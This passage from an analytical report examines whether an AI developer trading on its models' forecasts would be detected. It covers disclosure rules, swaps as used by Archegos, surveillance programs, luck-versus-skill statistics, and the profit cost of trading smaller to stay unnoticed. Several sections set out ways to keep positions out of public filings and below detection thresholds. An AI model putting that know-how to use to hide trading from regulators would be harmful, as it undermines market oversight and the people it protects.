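A developer with listed shares must also publish accounts. Anthropic has been listed since November 2026, and a trading profit of $7 billion a year would be too large for it to leave out. Alphabet could report a profit of that size less conspicuously, among its other investment gains. In the first quarter of 2025, it reported $11.2 billion of income from outside its main business, mostly because its stake in a private company had risen in value. Alphabet's auditors would still have access to the trading records. Listed companies may soon publish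 accounts less often, because the White House wants the SEC to let them report every six months, according to the accounting firm EY.

### What the public sees

The public can follow prices and trades within moments, but those data don't identify the traders. People learn traders' names mainly from Form 13F and the 5% ownership reports.

The duty to file Form 13F also applies to companies that invest only their own money. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, files one. The form covers only securities on a list that the SEC publishes every quarter. Arkolith's *The 13F Securities List* explains that short positions, swaps, futures, currencies and most bonds never appear. A manager can also ask the SEC to keep a position confidential temporarily, for instance while still buying it.

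New traders can wait much longer than 45 days to file. A company that first holds $100 million of listed securities in January 2027 doesn't have to file until mid-February 2028. Its first list shows only what it held on 31 December 2027, which leaves out anything it bought and sold earlier in the year. Medallion replaces its holdings dozens of times a year, so four lists a year reveal very little about its trading.

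The 5% report arrives sooner and can reveal more. A buyer who may want to influence the company files Schedule 13D, which lists the buyer's trades over the previous 60 days. Situational Awareness filed one for Core Scientific. A passive buyer can file the shorter Schedule 13G. Some institutions, such as banks and registered advisers, have until 45 days after the quarter ends to file it, but an AI developer that trades its own money would not normally qualify for that deadline.

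### $5 billion in one company or in 500

Suppose a developer starts buying in January 2027 with its own money and limits itself to a tenth of each stock's daily trading volume. If it puts $5 billion into a single company worth $100 billion, whose shares trade $500 million a day, it can buy $50 million a day and needs 100 trading days, or almost five months. If it instead puts $10 million into each of 500 companies whose shares trade $100 million a day, it can finish in one day.

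| Who learns of it | One company | 500 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers | With the first order | With the first order |
| Regulators, from the audit trail | Two trading days after each trade, without a name | Two trading days after each trade, without a name |
| SEC, from Form 13H | Within about ten days of the first purchases | Within about ten days of the purchase |
| Public, from a 5% report | Within five business days of passing 5%, around June 2027 | Never, if each company is worth more than $200 million |
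| Public, from Form 13F | By mid-February 2028, if still held at the end of 2027 | By mid-February 2028, if still held at the end of 2027 |

The $5 billion comes to exactly 5% of the single company, and the duty to report begins above 5%. By not going over 5%, the buyer could therefore stay out of public view until 2028. But the purchase would take months, and brokers and other traders could notice the steady buying of one company's shares. A large stake in one company can also require advance notice to the US antitrust authorities, unless the buyer owns no more than 10% and holds it purely as an investment.

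Spreading the money avoids the ownership report, but the SEC learns the developer's name at about the same time under either plan, because the large-trader thresholds count shares of all companies together. By the time the public sees a list of 500 holdings of similar size, a short-term trader will have sold them and bought others.

### Archegos

Bill Hwang's private investment firm, Archegos Capital Management, kept far larger positions out of public filings by using **total return swaps**. In these contracts, a bank pays its client any rise in a share's price, and the client pays the bank any fall, plus interest. If a client puts up $15 million for a swap on $100 million of shares and the price rises by 10%, the client gains $10 million, as if it owned the shares. The bank usually buys the shares to protect itself, so it appears in the records as their owner.

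US prosecutors say Archegos's capital grew from about $1.5 billion to more than $36 billion between March 2020 and March 2021, and its exposure from $10 billion to $160 billion. Its swaps covered more than half of the freely traded shares of the media company ViacomCBS. None of this appeared on a Form 13F, because swaps are not on the SEC's list. Archegos also filed no Form PF, because it managed the wealth of Hwang and his family, not outsiders' money.

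Each bank knew the size of its own swaps with Archegos, but Archegos's staff misled the banks about its swaps with the others. On 25 March 2021, after ViacomCBS's share price had fallen sharply, Archegos told the banks together that it had about $120 billion of exposure and $9–10 billion of capital left. The banks then sold the shares they held against the swaps. They lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse. A jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, and the judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

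US rules have since closed part of this gap. In November 2021, banks began reporting swaps on individual shares to databases that regulators can search, so the SEC can in principle add up one client's swaps at several banks. The public can see the individual contracts but not the names of the parties.

In December 2021, the SEC also proposed making traders publicly disclose large swap positions by the next business day. The threshold for many swaps on shares would have been $300 million. The SEC never adopted the rule, and in 2025 it withdrew most of the proposals still pending from the previous administration, as EY notes. In 2023, it shortened the usual deadline for reporting a 5% stake from ten days to five business days. But it dropped a plan to include many swaps that pay out in cash when calculating the 5%, and issued guidance on when existing rules already cover them. The European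 Union and Britain do count such swaps.

A developer could therefore still use swaps to keep a large position in US shares out of public filings. But it would have to reveal the position to its banks, which would probably ask harder questions than they did in 2020.

### Renaissance's tax dispute

Renaissance's tax dispute made some of Medallion's profits public long after the trades. From about 1999, Deutsche Bank and Barclays sold the firm contracts called **basket options**. For each option, the bank opened an account in its own name, put in about $9 for every $1 Renaissance paid for the option, and let Renaissance choose the trades. After more than a year, Renaissance collected the account's profits through the option.

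Many of the trades inside the account lasted only seconds or days. US investors pay a higher tax rate on gains from investments held for a year or less, but Renaissance treated the profit as a single long-term gain on the option. For most of the period, the top rates were 35% for short-term gains and 15% for long-term ones, a difference of $200 million on a profit of $1 billion.

The US Internal Revenue Service objected to such contracts in a 2010 memorandum. In 2014, a Senate subcommittee published an investigation with figures that Renaissance had never disclosed. The subcommittee reported about $34 billion in profits from the options by 2013 and tens of millions of trades a year, and it estimated that Renaissance's investors had avoided $6.8 billion in tax.

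In September 2021, current and former Renaissance executives and their families agreed to pay as much as $7 billion in tax, interest and penalties for 2005 to 2015. The settlement came 16 years after the first year it covered.

Renaissance attracted this attention more because of how it reported its profits than because of their size. A developer that paid the ordinary tax rate would give the tax authority much less reason to examine individual trades. Even this investigation did not reveal how Renaissance forecast prices, though it did reveal the firm's profits, leverage and trading speed.

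### Currencies, bonds and cryptocurrency

Nobody keeps a complete record of currency trading, which averaged $9.6 trillion a day in April 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements. Most of it is done in private deals between banks and their customers. US and European trade databases cover many currency derivatives but not ordinary purchases of one currency with another for immediate delivery.

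A trader who bought $5 billion of euros this way would account for about 0.05% of a day's trading, and perhaps only a few banks would know the buyer's name. The US Treasury collects weekly reports only from American participants whose currency contracts exceed $50 billion at the end of a quarter.

Most US bonds also trade privately, or **over the counter**, but dealers must report those trades to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers. The public can see the price of most corporate bond trades within 15 minutes, but not who traded or the exact size of the largest trades. Regulators can ask the dealer for the customer's name, as they do for shares.

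Cryptocurrency transactions are easier to see than share trades, but harder to link to a person. Within minutes, anyone can see a transfer on a public blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns the currency. The ledger gives an address instead of a name, but once someone links an address to its owner, they can see everything the owner has done with it. The first Alpha Arena contest took place on Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on a blockchain, so spectators could watch the language models' positions as they changed.

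Most large exchanges instead record trades in their own private databases, and only deposits and withdrawals reach the blockchain. The exchange normally knows its customer's name, but regulators have no database like the Consolidated Audit Trail to combine orders from all exchanges. Tax authorities are starting to get more information. Exchanges in the European Union had to begin collecting data on their customers' transactions in January 2026, and the first reports are due in 2027.

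## How do regulators pick out abnormal trading, and how much do they miss?

Regulators store far more trading records than their staff could read, so they use computer programs to look for signs of illegal trading and pick out the few traders worth investigating. High profits can lead an investigator to ask questions, but earning them is not an offence.

### What the law forbids

Most market surveillance targets manipulation, insider dealing and fraud. Manipulation means trading, or spreading false information, to create a misleading price. Insider dealing means trading on important information the public does not have. Fraud by a fund usually means lying to investors about what the fund owns or earns. A developer whose AI reads public filings and price records, and forecasts better than anyone else, does none of these things. Under European Union rules, research based on public data is not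 in itself inside information.

India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), took the same view in its 2025 case against Jane Street. SEBI wrote that profits can be "a useful alert" for choosing which days to examine, but that "trading profits by themselves are certainly not an indication of any illegality" (National Stock Exchange of India, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street*, 2025).

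The limits of insider dealing are less clear. In the United States, trading on secret information is usually illegal only if the trader betrays someone's trust by using it, or got it from a person who did. *Trading ahead of barbarians' arrival at the gate* (Chabakauri, Fos and Jiang, 2026) describes the boundary as blurry and getting blurrier. It studies a chief executive who trades in his own company's shares because he suspects that an activist investor is about to buy them. He has no direct information about the activist's plans, but he can guess them better than outsiders can.

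An AI developer's customers type confidential documents into its models, and some of those customers are lawyers and bankers working on mergers. Using that text to trade would probably be insider dealing, so a developer with suspiciously good trades would need to show that its trading models never saw customers' data.

The developer also knows about its own unreleased products, which may hurt other companies. Using inside information about one company to trade another company's shares is called **shadow trading**. *The Placebo Effect of Insider Dealing Regulation* (2025) argues that shadow trading does the same harm as ordinary insider dealing, but that regulators in the EU, Britain and the United States aggressively pursue only the ordinary kind. A US jury did find a former biotech executive liable for shadow trading in 2024, but he had used his employer's secrets for himself. A developer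 that shorts software companies before launching a rival product is acting on its own plans and may not be breaching anyone's trust.

### From an alert to a list of names

Exchanges and FINRA, which oversees American brokers, run programs that compare orders with known patterns of manipulation. In one pattern, a trader places large buy orders that he intends to cancel. Other buyers see the apparent demand and raise their bids, and he sells to them and cancels his orders. A program can look for accounts that repeatedly cancel large orders on one side of the market just after trading on the other. Honest market makers also cancel most of their orders, so an analyst has to check each alert.

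Other programs look for trading ahead of news. FINRA's system, SONAR, detects unusual prices and volumes and matches them with companies' filings, according to Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*

Suppose a company announces that it has agreed to a takeover, its shares jump by 30%, and the program finds that trading had tripled during the week before. FINRA's analysts get the buyers' names from brokers, and ask the company and its advisers for a list of who knew about the deal and when they learned of it. They compare the two lists for shared employers, addresses or family names, and may ask the people who knew whether they recognise any of the buyers. If the analysts find a connection, they refer the case to the SEC.

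An AI developer's trading company might well be among the buyers. But if it has no connection to anyone who knew about the deal, a review of that one takeover would normally end there.

### Traders who are right too often

Most insider dealing investigations used to begin with a news report or a referral about one company's shares, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2016). Since 2010, the SEC has also searched for traders with a suspicious record across many companies. Its Analysis and Detection Center searches billions of rows of trading data, covering 15 years, for people who have repeatedly made well-timed trades before corporate news (Fortune, 2016). One person it found was Gary Pusey, a plumber who pleaded guilty to insider trading in 2016.

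The SEC's main program for detecting abnormal trading, ARTEMIS, combines past trades with information about account holders, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. It can compare many traders across many companies and years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Data Analysis in Insider Trading Investigations* (2019) describes a case that the SEC brought even though the traders had allegedly used shell companies, code words and self-deleting messages to hide their link to the source.

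A few trades can be enough to stand out. Suppose a typical company has a one-in-1,000 chance of receiving a takeover bid in any given week. If someone only ever buys shares in three companies, and each receives a bid within a week of the purchase, the chance of this happening by luck is one in a billion. But a fund that buys shares in 3,000 companies should expect about three bids within a week of buying, so investigators also have to count the purchases that weren't followed by a bid.

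This makes an AI that places thousands of small bets much harder to pick out than one that places a few very large ones. If an AI predicted takeovers from public information and bet heavily on them, its trades would look exactly like an insider's.

It is also easier to find suspicious trades than to prove them illegal. Barkow and Riely, two lawyers at Jenner & Block, discuss how to weigh a case that rests mainly on trading patterns. Their example is the SEC's case against Sean Wygovsky, a trader accused of buying shares in relatives' accounts before his employer's large orders went through. Investigators could match the suspicious trades to orders that Wygovsky knew about. If an AI used only public information, they would find no inside information to match to its trades.

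The search had produced nine cases by late 2016, about 7% of the insider dealing cases the SEC had brought since 2014. Most investigations still began with one company's news, so a trader with a remarkable record across many companies was less likely to attract attention than one who bought heavily before a single takeover.

### Returns that do not fit the strategy

The SEC created another screen, for hedge funds, after Bernard Madoff's fund collapsed in 2008. Its staff compare a fund's reported returns with its stated strategy and other benchmarks, and look more closely at funds that don't fit (SEC, 2011). Its enforcement director, Robert Khuzami, told Congress the agency was looking at funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%, according to the law firm Paul Hastings.

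In one of these cases, the SEC alleged that the manager of an emerging-market debt fund gave brokers made-up prices for two investments, which the brokers passed on to the fund's valuation firm. This overstated the fund's holdings by as much as $163 million in August 2008. In another, the manager exaggerated past performance and made the returns look steadier than they were. The screen worked in these cases because false returns often look better than real ones.

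Medallion beats the index by far more than 3%, but SEC examiners reportedly found nothing wrong at Renaissance. A developer that trades only its own money is less exposed to the screen than Renaissance is, because it doesn't report returns to outside investors or claim to follow a strategy.

### What AI adds to surveillance

In 2019, the Nasdaq stock exchange began using deep learning to search for manipulation. Analysts label examples of suspicious trading, and the program learns to find similar ones. By December 2026, regulators were using AI to monitor exposures and communication, as Davis reported in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (2026).

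Better monitoring of exposures could reveal a large position that a trader has spread over many accounts. Monitoring communication helps catch people who pass on tips, but an AI that makes its own forecasts has no tipster. A program trained on past offences is also unlikely to flag good forecasting, because its examples didn't include any. Regulators could build a program that ranks all traders by skill, but they would have to decide how good a record must be before luck stops being a reasonable explanation.

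### How long luck remains a possible explanation

The answer depends on the trader's Sharpe ratio. If a trader earns m above the safe rate in an average year, with a volatility of s, the expected total over T years is mT. The standard deviation of that total is only s√T, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Dividing one by the other gives

z = mT / (s√T) = S√T

where S = m/s is the yearly Sharpe ratio. z is the number of standard deviations by which the record beats what a trader without skill would expect. To reach a given threshold, the trader needs (threshold ÷ S)² years.

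| Yearly Sharpe ratio | Time to reach z = 2 | Time to reach z = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 25 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 6.3 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 2.8 years |
| 5 | 2 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 2 weeks | 3 months |

These are typical times, and a lucky trader would get there sooner.

A z of 2 is fairly good evidence for a single trader chosen in advance, since luck alone produces it only about one time in 44. But it is poor evidence when a regulator searches many accounts for the best records. The next table assumes a million accounts whose owners have no skill.

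| Threshold | Accounts that pass by luck |
|---|---|
| 2 | 22,800 |
| 3 | 1,350 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 0.3 |

With a threshold of 3, investigators would have 1,350 lucky traders to question and perhaps a handful of skilled ones. With a threshold of 5, they would expect fewer than one false alarm. If they repeated the search every month, the false alarms would add up, so they might need an even higher threshold.

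Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated a strategy that traded on ChatGPT's reading of headlines. In its best quarter, the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 6.54, equivalent to a z-score of about 3.3 for those three months. Among a million unskilled accounts, around 500 would do as well by luck in the same quarter.

Trading that relies on many small advantages takes many trades to recognise. If Medallion is right on 50.75% of its trades, and its wins and losses are the same size, an observer would need about 111,000 independent trades to reach a z-score of 5. A fund that trades thousands of securities every day might make that many within months. But an account that bought before 100 earnings announcements, 90 of which brought good news, would have a z-score of 8 if good and bad news were equally likely.

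Skill is hardest to tell from luck in slow bets. A trader who correctly forecasts that a whole stock market will rise by an extra 10% a year, when its volatility is 15%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.67 and would need 56 years to reach a t-statistic of 5. The largest profits an AI lead might bring would come from bets like this, so they would provide the weakest statistical evidence of skill, although people would still notice the size of the positions.

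The formula also assumes that returns follow a bell curve, but some strategies have a good record only because their bad month has not come yet. Suppose a trader sells insurance against market crashes, which earns 1% in 99 months out of 100 and loses 99% in the other. The trader makes nothing on average, but about 70% of such traders would get through three years without a loss, and their returns would show no volatility.

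A trading record too good to be luck may still have an ordinary explanation. In 2014, Virtu Financial, an American market maker, told prospective investors that it had lost money on only one of 1,238 trading days. If its daily results followed a bell curve, its yearly Sharpe ratio would be about 50, and it would pass the threshold of 5 in less than three trading days. Market makers earn a little on each of a huge number of trades, so a high Sharpe ratio alone would not distinguish an advanced AI from a fast trading firm.

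Regulators would also have to calculate the Sharpe ratio themselves, from incomplete records. If an AI bought shares and sold index futures to hedge them, the American audit trail would show only the share purchases, so the AI's returns would appear to rise and fall with the market. Its measured Sharpe ratio could then be much lower than its true one.

### How much insider dealing goes undetected

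Researchers can estimate how much insider dealing goes undetected from the pattern of the cases that prosecutors find. Patel and Putniņš used 453 American cases that involved a merger or an earnings announcement between 1996 and 2016. They estimate that someone traded illegally before about 20% of mergers and 5% of earnings announcements, and that the authorities detected and prosecuted about 14% of this trading.

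| Type of news | Share with insider dealing (95% confidence interval) | Share of that detected and prosecuted (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Mergers | 19.8% (16.2–22.8%) | 13.8% (12.0–15.8%) |
| Earnings | 5.1% (3.1–8.9%) | 14.3% (11.1–16.6%) |

Their method, **detection-controlled estimation**, uses one equation for the chance V that someone trades illegally before an announcement, and another for the chance D that the authorities catch and prosecute it. The data show only the product, V × D, which is about 2.7% for mergers. The product would be about the same if 20% of mergers involved insider dealing and prosecutors caught 14% of it, or if 3% did and prosecutors caught 90%.

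Patel and Putniņš separate the two by using facts that should each affect only one of the equations. A merger with many advisers has more people who could leak it, which raises V. A larger SEC budget raises D, but would-be insiders are unlikely to know about it when they decide to trade.

Suppose a larger budget doubles the odds of catching each offender. If prosecutors used to catch 14% of offenders, they now catch about 25%, and the number of cases rises by three-quarters. If they used to catch 90%, they now catch about 95%, and the number of cases hardly changes. The size of the rise therefore gives a clue to what share of offenders they were missing before.

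Patel and Putniņš also assume that unusual prices and volumes before an announcement affect detection but not the decision to trade. This assumption is questionable because illegal trading can itself cause unusual volume. They got similar results with other choices of variables. The SEC's informal inquiries, which they had kept out of the model, also supported their estimates of how common insider dealing is. The estimate for earnings is less reliable than the one for mergers because it is based on only 88 cases.

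Studies that use other data give comparable figures. Fortune (2014) reported that professors at New York University and McGill University examined 1,859 US deals from 1996 to 2012 and found unusual options trading in the 30 days before the announcement in about a quarter of them. Patel and Putniņš note that this count may include people who traded on rumours or guessed that a merger was coming, and that it misses insiders who bought shares instead of options.

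*Insider trading footprints* (Katselas and Osborne, 2025) uses the same method as Patel and Putniņš to estimate that 17.8% of merger announcements in Australia involved insider dealing and that regulators detected 29.6% of it. Even the cases regulators found had left little trace in prices.

Manipulation may be even harder to catch. Patel and Putniņš cite an earlier estimate by Comerton-Forde and Putniņš that American and Canadian authorities detect and prosecute one in 300 cases of manipulated closing prices.

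Patel and Putniņš found that the chance of detecting insider dealing before earnings announcements rose to 30% in 2016, after the SEC began paying whistleblowers in 2010. Whistleblowers are also a risk for an AI developer, since many employees might know about its trading, but they would have no crime to report if the trading was lawful.

These detection rates count only cases that ended in prosecution, so they leave out traders whom investigators noticed, questioned and let go. A lawful AI trader would belong to that group, so the rates don't measure the chance that a regulator would notice it. Patel and Putniņš also found that the authorities are more likely to act when prices and volumes rise sharply before an announcement. By the square-root law, an AI that limits itself to 1% of a day's volume moves the price of a typical share by about 0.2%, which is too little to stand out.

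An investigator who questioned the AI's owner could test whether the AI's trades did well everywhere or only where it might have inside information. In a 2026 paper summarised by Alpha Architect, Hvide and Nielsen applied a similar test to executives below the top level of their companies. When these executives bought their own employer's shares, they earned 0.68% to 1.01% more than expected over the next month, but they had no such success with unrelated shares. A developer's AI should do about equally well across hundreds of companies that have no connection to the developer. That would help to rule out insider dealing, but it would also show the investigator how good the AI was at trading.

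### Madoff's missing options

Harry Markopolos, an options specialist in Boston, worked out that Madoff was a fraud years before the SEC did, and part of his evidence concerned capacity. His employer had asked him to design a product to compete with Madoff's. Madoff claimed to buy shares in a few dozen large American companies and protect them with put options on the S&P 100 index, which pay out if the index falls. He said he paid for this protection by selling call options, which meant giving up part of the gain if the index rose.

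This strategy needs enough put options to cover all the shares. In late 2005, the S&P 100 stood at about 570, and one option contract covered 100 times the index, or $57,000. Markopolos estimated that Madoff managed at least $20 billion, which would have required about 350,000 put contracts. He argued that the exchange did not have that many, and traders there had not seen orders near that size. Madoff could have bought options privately from banks, but Markopolos thought this would have cost too much and that the banks would have had to use the same exchange to cover their own risk.

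Markopolos first wrote to the SEC in 2000. In 2005 he sent it a memorandum, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud*, listing about thirty warning signs. SEC staff questioned Madoff and caught him in contradictions, but never checked with an independent party whether his trades had taken place. Madoff confessed in December 2008, when his customers' statements showed about $65 billion that did not exist. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about him since 1992.

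Anyone who knows a trader's claimed method and the size of the market can make the same kind of calculation. In the earlier square-root example, a 0.2% edge in a share with $10 billion of daily trading earned at most $136,000. A firm that claimed to make $7 billion a year from such trades would need about 200 of them every trading day, but only a handful of companies' shares have $10 billion of daily trading. An investigator could conclude that the firm's explanation was false without knowing how it really made the money.

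The calculation works only if the trader has told someone how much it earns and how. Madoff had to tell his investors, but a developer trading with its own money could keep this private, at least until a lender, a tax authority or a shareholder asked. The Madoff case also shows that a regulator can receive a correct analysis several times and still fail to act on it.

### Jane Street's profits in India

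In April 2024, Jane Street sued a rival firm, Millennium, and two of its own former traders, accusing them of stealing a valuable trading strategy. Jane Street tried to keep the details secret, but a court hearing in New York revealed that the strategy involved Indian options, and newspapers reported that it had earned about $1 billion in 2023. By its own account, India's market regulator, SEBI, began to look at Jane Street's trading after reading these reports, although India's National Stock Exchange already had records of the trades.

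SEBI easily traced the profits to Jane Street, which traded through four companies in India, Singapore and Hong Kong. It first linked the companies by the janestreet.com address they had given when they opened their trading accounts, then confirmed the link from published financial statements. Together, the companies made 365 billion rupees (about $4.3 billion at the July 2025 exchange rate) between January 2023 and March 2025.

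SEBI chose which of Jane Street's trading days to examine by ranking them by profit on options on Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. It took the 30 most profitable days, kept the 19 on which options expired, and examined the trading minute by minute. Combined with one day from an earlier review, this examination left 18 days for detailed study.

The most profitable day was 17 January 2024. According to SEBI, Jane Street spent the morning buying about $515 million of the banks' shares and futures, which supported the index while the market was falling. It accounted for 15–25% of all trading in most of these shares. At the same time, it built up a position worth $3.8 billion in options that would gain if the index fell. In the afternoon it sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. Jane Street made about $87 million on options that day, far more than it lost on the shares.

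A trader who pushes a price up and then sells normally loses money, but in the alleged scheme Jane Street took that loss in a small market and made its profit in a much larger one. On that day, trading in Bank Nifty options was equivalent to 353 times the trading in the banks' shares. Over the 15 days on which SEBI says Jane Street used this method, the firm lost only about $24 million on the shares and futures.

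SEBI says Jane Street placed large orders shortly before the close on six other days, three of them in May 2025, to move the index to a level that suited its options. The exchange had warned the firm in February 2025 to avoid such patterns.

On 3 July 2025, SEBI temporarily barred Jane Street from trading in India and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees, then worth $570 million (Fortune, 2025). This was the alleged illegal profit for the 21 days, equal to about 13% of Jane Street's total profit up to March. The order came 15 months after the newspaper reports and 30 months after the start of the period SEBI examined.

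Jane Street denies manipulation and has called its trading ordinary arbitrage, which means buying something where it is cheap and selling the equivalent where it is expensive. An arbitrageur would normally hold equal amounts on each side, but SEBI says the firm's options position on 17 January was 7.3 times as large as its position in shares and futures, which counts against this explanation.

But some of SEBI's evidence is weak. To measure Jane Street's effect on prices, SEBI added up how far the price of each Jane Street trade was above or below the price of the previous trade in the market. For ICICI Bank, the total was +1,653 rupees for Jane Street and −1,659 rupees for everyone else, while the share cost about 990 rupees and fell by 6. A total larger than the share price mostly counts small movements back and forth, so it shows that Jane Street was buying aggressively but not how far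 it moved the price.

Jane Street's lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the shares in the index had risen at times when the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also says that earlier surveillance reports by the exchange and SEBI found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). If that is right, analysts who had the trading records reached the opposite conclusion from the one SEBI published in July 2025.

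The case was still undecided in late 2026. Jane Street deposited the money and SEBI lifted the trading ban, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Most of the argument since the ban was lifted has been about documents. According to Asianet Newsable, the tribunal told SEBI in September 2025 to pause its hearings with the firm, which delayed any final order.

Jane Street wants the full order records, including who was on the other side of its trades. SEBI replied that the firm was asking for an "absurd" amount of data, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). SEBI also argued that the other traders' names were irrelevant because it had not accused them of collusion. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported that the tribunal finished hearing both sides on this question on 21 October 2026 and put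 off its decision. SEBI told the tribunal that its investigation was continuing.

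## What would staying unnoticed cost, and would being noticed expose the AI?

A trader who places smaller orders than Jane Street did in India moves prices less and leaves less for surveillance programs to detect, but also earns less. Reducing order size slightly lowers profit only a little, unless the trader's edge is very large.

### How much profit survives at a smaller size

Under the square-root law, a trade is most profitable when it moves the price by the whole edge. If a trader buys only a fraction f of that amount, the price moves by √f times the edge, and the average cost is two-thirds of that. The share of the maximum profit that remains is

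3f − 2f√f

| Size, compared with the best size | Profit kept | Price movement, as a share of the edge | Profit per dollar invested, compared with the best size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 50% | 79% | 71% | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 24% | 32% | 2.4 times |
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 2.8 times |

In the earlier example of a 0.2% edge in a share with $10 billion of daily trading, the most profitable purchase is $204 million, which earns $136,000. A purchase of $51 million, or 0.5% of the day's volume, earns $68,000. If the trader pays the same market impact again when selling, the most profitable purchase is a quarter as large and the price movements in the table halve, but the other columns stay the same.

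The better an AI's forecasts are, the more its owner gives up by trading less to stay unnoticed. With a 1% edge in the same share, buying 10% of the day's volume earns about $7 million, while buying 1% earns about $900,000. Price impact reduces a large edge so little that profit falls almost in proportion to the size of the trade.

Smaller trades also make the trader's record look more remarkable. At a quarter of the best size, the expected profit halves but the risk falls to a quarter, so the Sharpe ratio doubles. Someone who could see the profits, such as a prime broker, could then rule out luck in a quarter of the time.

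### What limits spreading over many markets

A trader can try to make up for smaller trades by making more of them. Earning $7 billion a year takes about 200 trades a day at the best size, 400 at a quarter of that size and 860 at a tenth. Few shares are traded heavily enough for this. In a share with the same volatility but $100 million of daily trading, the best trade on a 0.2% edge earns $1,360, so the trader needs a hundred such shares to replace one heavily traded share.

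The trades also have to succeed or fail independently. If the results of N equal trades have an average correlation of ρ, they reduce risk only as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent trades would. With a correlation of just 0.01, a thousand trades are worth about 91 independent ones, and no number of trades is worth more than 100.

Correlations can also rise suddenly, as they did in August 2007. Some of the quantitative funds that lost money then had diversified across bonds, short-term share trading and long-term patterns such as value and momentum. But many had borrowed to buy the same mixture, as the newsletter Capital Gains describes, so all of these strategies fell together. An AI that found its own trades would be less exposed to this than one that used the same data and methods as everyone else.

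### If every trade became public

In Kyle's model, an insider profits because market makers cannot tell his orders from those of noise traders. *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds a rule to the model that the insider must announce the size of each order after it goes through. With this rule, prices reflect his information sooner and he earns less.

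In the earlier example, a share costs $100 and the AI knows it is worth $103. If there were two rounds of trading and the AI's first order depended only on the share's value, market makers could work out the $103 from the announcement, and the AI would earn nothing in the second round.

But market makers could not safely rely on the announcement either. Cao, Ma and Ye (2015) explain in *Disclosure, Learning, and Coordination* that if market makers were certain they had learned the value, further orders would not move the price. The AI could then place a misleading first order and trade as much as it liked at the wrong price. Because the AI would be tempted to do this, a simple rule linking the order to the value cannot be an equilibrium.

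In equilibrium, the insider adds a random number of shares to every order except the last. With the same total noise trading as before, the AI's first order averages 500,000 shares, with a standard deviation of 500,000, so about one time in six it sells shares it knows are underpriced. Huddart and colleagues call this added randomness dissimulation, and suggest it as one reason insiders sometimes trade against their own information.

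The AI is willing to do this because it expects the same total profit whatever the random number is. If it buys more in the first round, it earns more in that round, but the announcement moves the price closer to $103 and leaves less to earn in the second. A purchase of 500,000 shares raises the expected price to $100.75 when it goes through, and to $101.50 once market makers learn who bought.

Yan, Yang and colleagues, in *Kyle Meets Friedman*, restate this model in a form that gives the size of the loss. Over two rounds, the insider earns about a fifth less than without disclosure. Their formula also implies that when total noise trading is fixed, an insider who must disclose earns the same amount however many rounds there are. Disclosure therefore takes away everything the insider would have gained from trading gradually:

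| Rounds of trading | Average profit without disclosure | Average profit with disclosure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million | None |
| 2 | $1.86 million | $1.5 million | 19% |
| 10 | About $2.5 million | $1.5 million | About 40% |
| Continuous | $3 million | $1.5 million | 50% |

Real disclosure is much weaker than this. Yan and colleagues treat Form 13F as a signal that shows market makers the insider's trades with some error. In the two-round case, the insider adds random trades only if the variance of that error is less than half the variance of noise trading in each round. Otherwise, he trades on his information alone.

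An insider who keeps learning also has less reason to add random trades. If he expects to learn at least as much before the second round of trading as he knew in the first, he trades on all his information at once. A short-term AI trader with new forecasts every day is in a similar position, and a quarterly list of holdings comes too late to affect most of its trades. Disclosure would cost more if the trader were slowly buying shares in a company it thought was worth far more than its price, because it would still be buying when the 5% ownership report came out.

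Rivals also change the effect of disclosure. *Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) studies several insiders who have the same information and must announce their trades. As trading becomes more frequent, prices reflect that information almost at once, even faster than when such rivals don't have to announce their trades.

But if two insiders know different things, each can learn from the other's announcements. Cao and colleagues found that this can raise their profits when each insider's information is poor on its own but valuable when combined with the other's. With more than two insiders, disclosure always lowered profits. A developer whose AI already knows more than everyone else's would learn little from rivals' trades and would give away a lot by disclosing its own.

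Trading the same share in several venues may not help. In *Market Fragmentation, Dissimulation, and the Disclosure of Insider Trades*, Cespa and Colla modeled an insider who uses two venues. In their model, if dealers see only what happens in their own venue, splitting the trades doesn't change how much disclosure improves prices.

Evidence from company executives, who must report trades in their own firms' shares, partly supports the theory. *Perks or Peanuts* found that when reporting rules or enforcement become stricter, executives' percentage returns on these trades fall, but their dollar profits do not always fall significantly. The typical executive earned little from these trades, so this is weak evidence about a trader with billions of dollars.

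### How the risk of punishment changes trading

Insiders who trade illegally have a stronger reason to be careful. In *Legal Risk and Insider Trading*, Kacperczyk and Pagnotta extended a model like Kyle's to include a regulator who looks for abnormal orders and may prosecute and fine the insider. When the expected punishment rises, the insider trades less in total and does a larger share of it early. Without a regulator, he would trade most heavily just before the news came out, but large orders are more likely to lead to prosecution, so he spreads his trading more evenly.

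The model was tested on more than 6,500 trades from 530 SEC cases, covering 1995 to 2018. Between the tip and the announcement, share prices moved by an average of 49% for mergers and 18% for earnings. The median insider made two trades over two weeks and earned about $95,000. The median financial penalty was $160,000.

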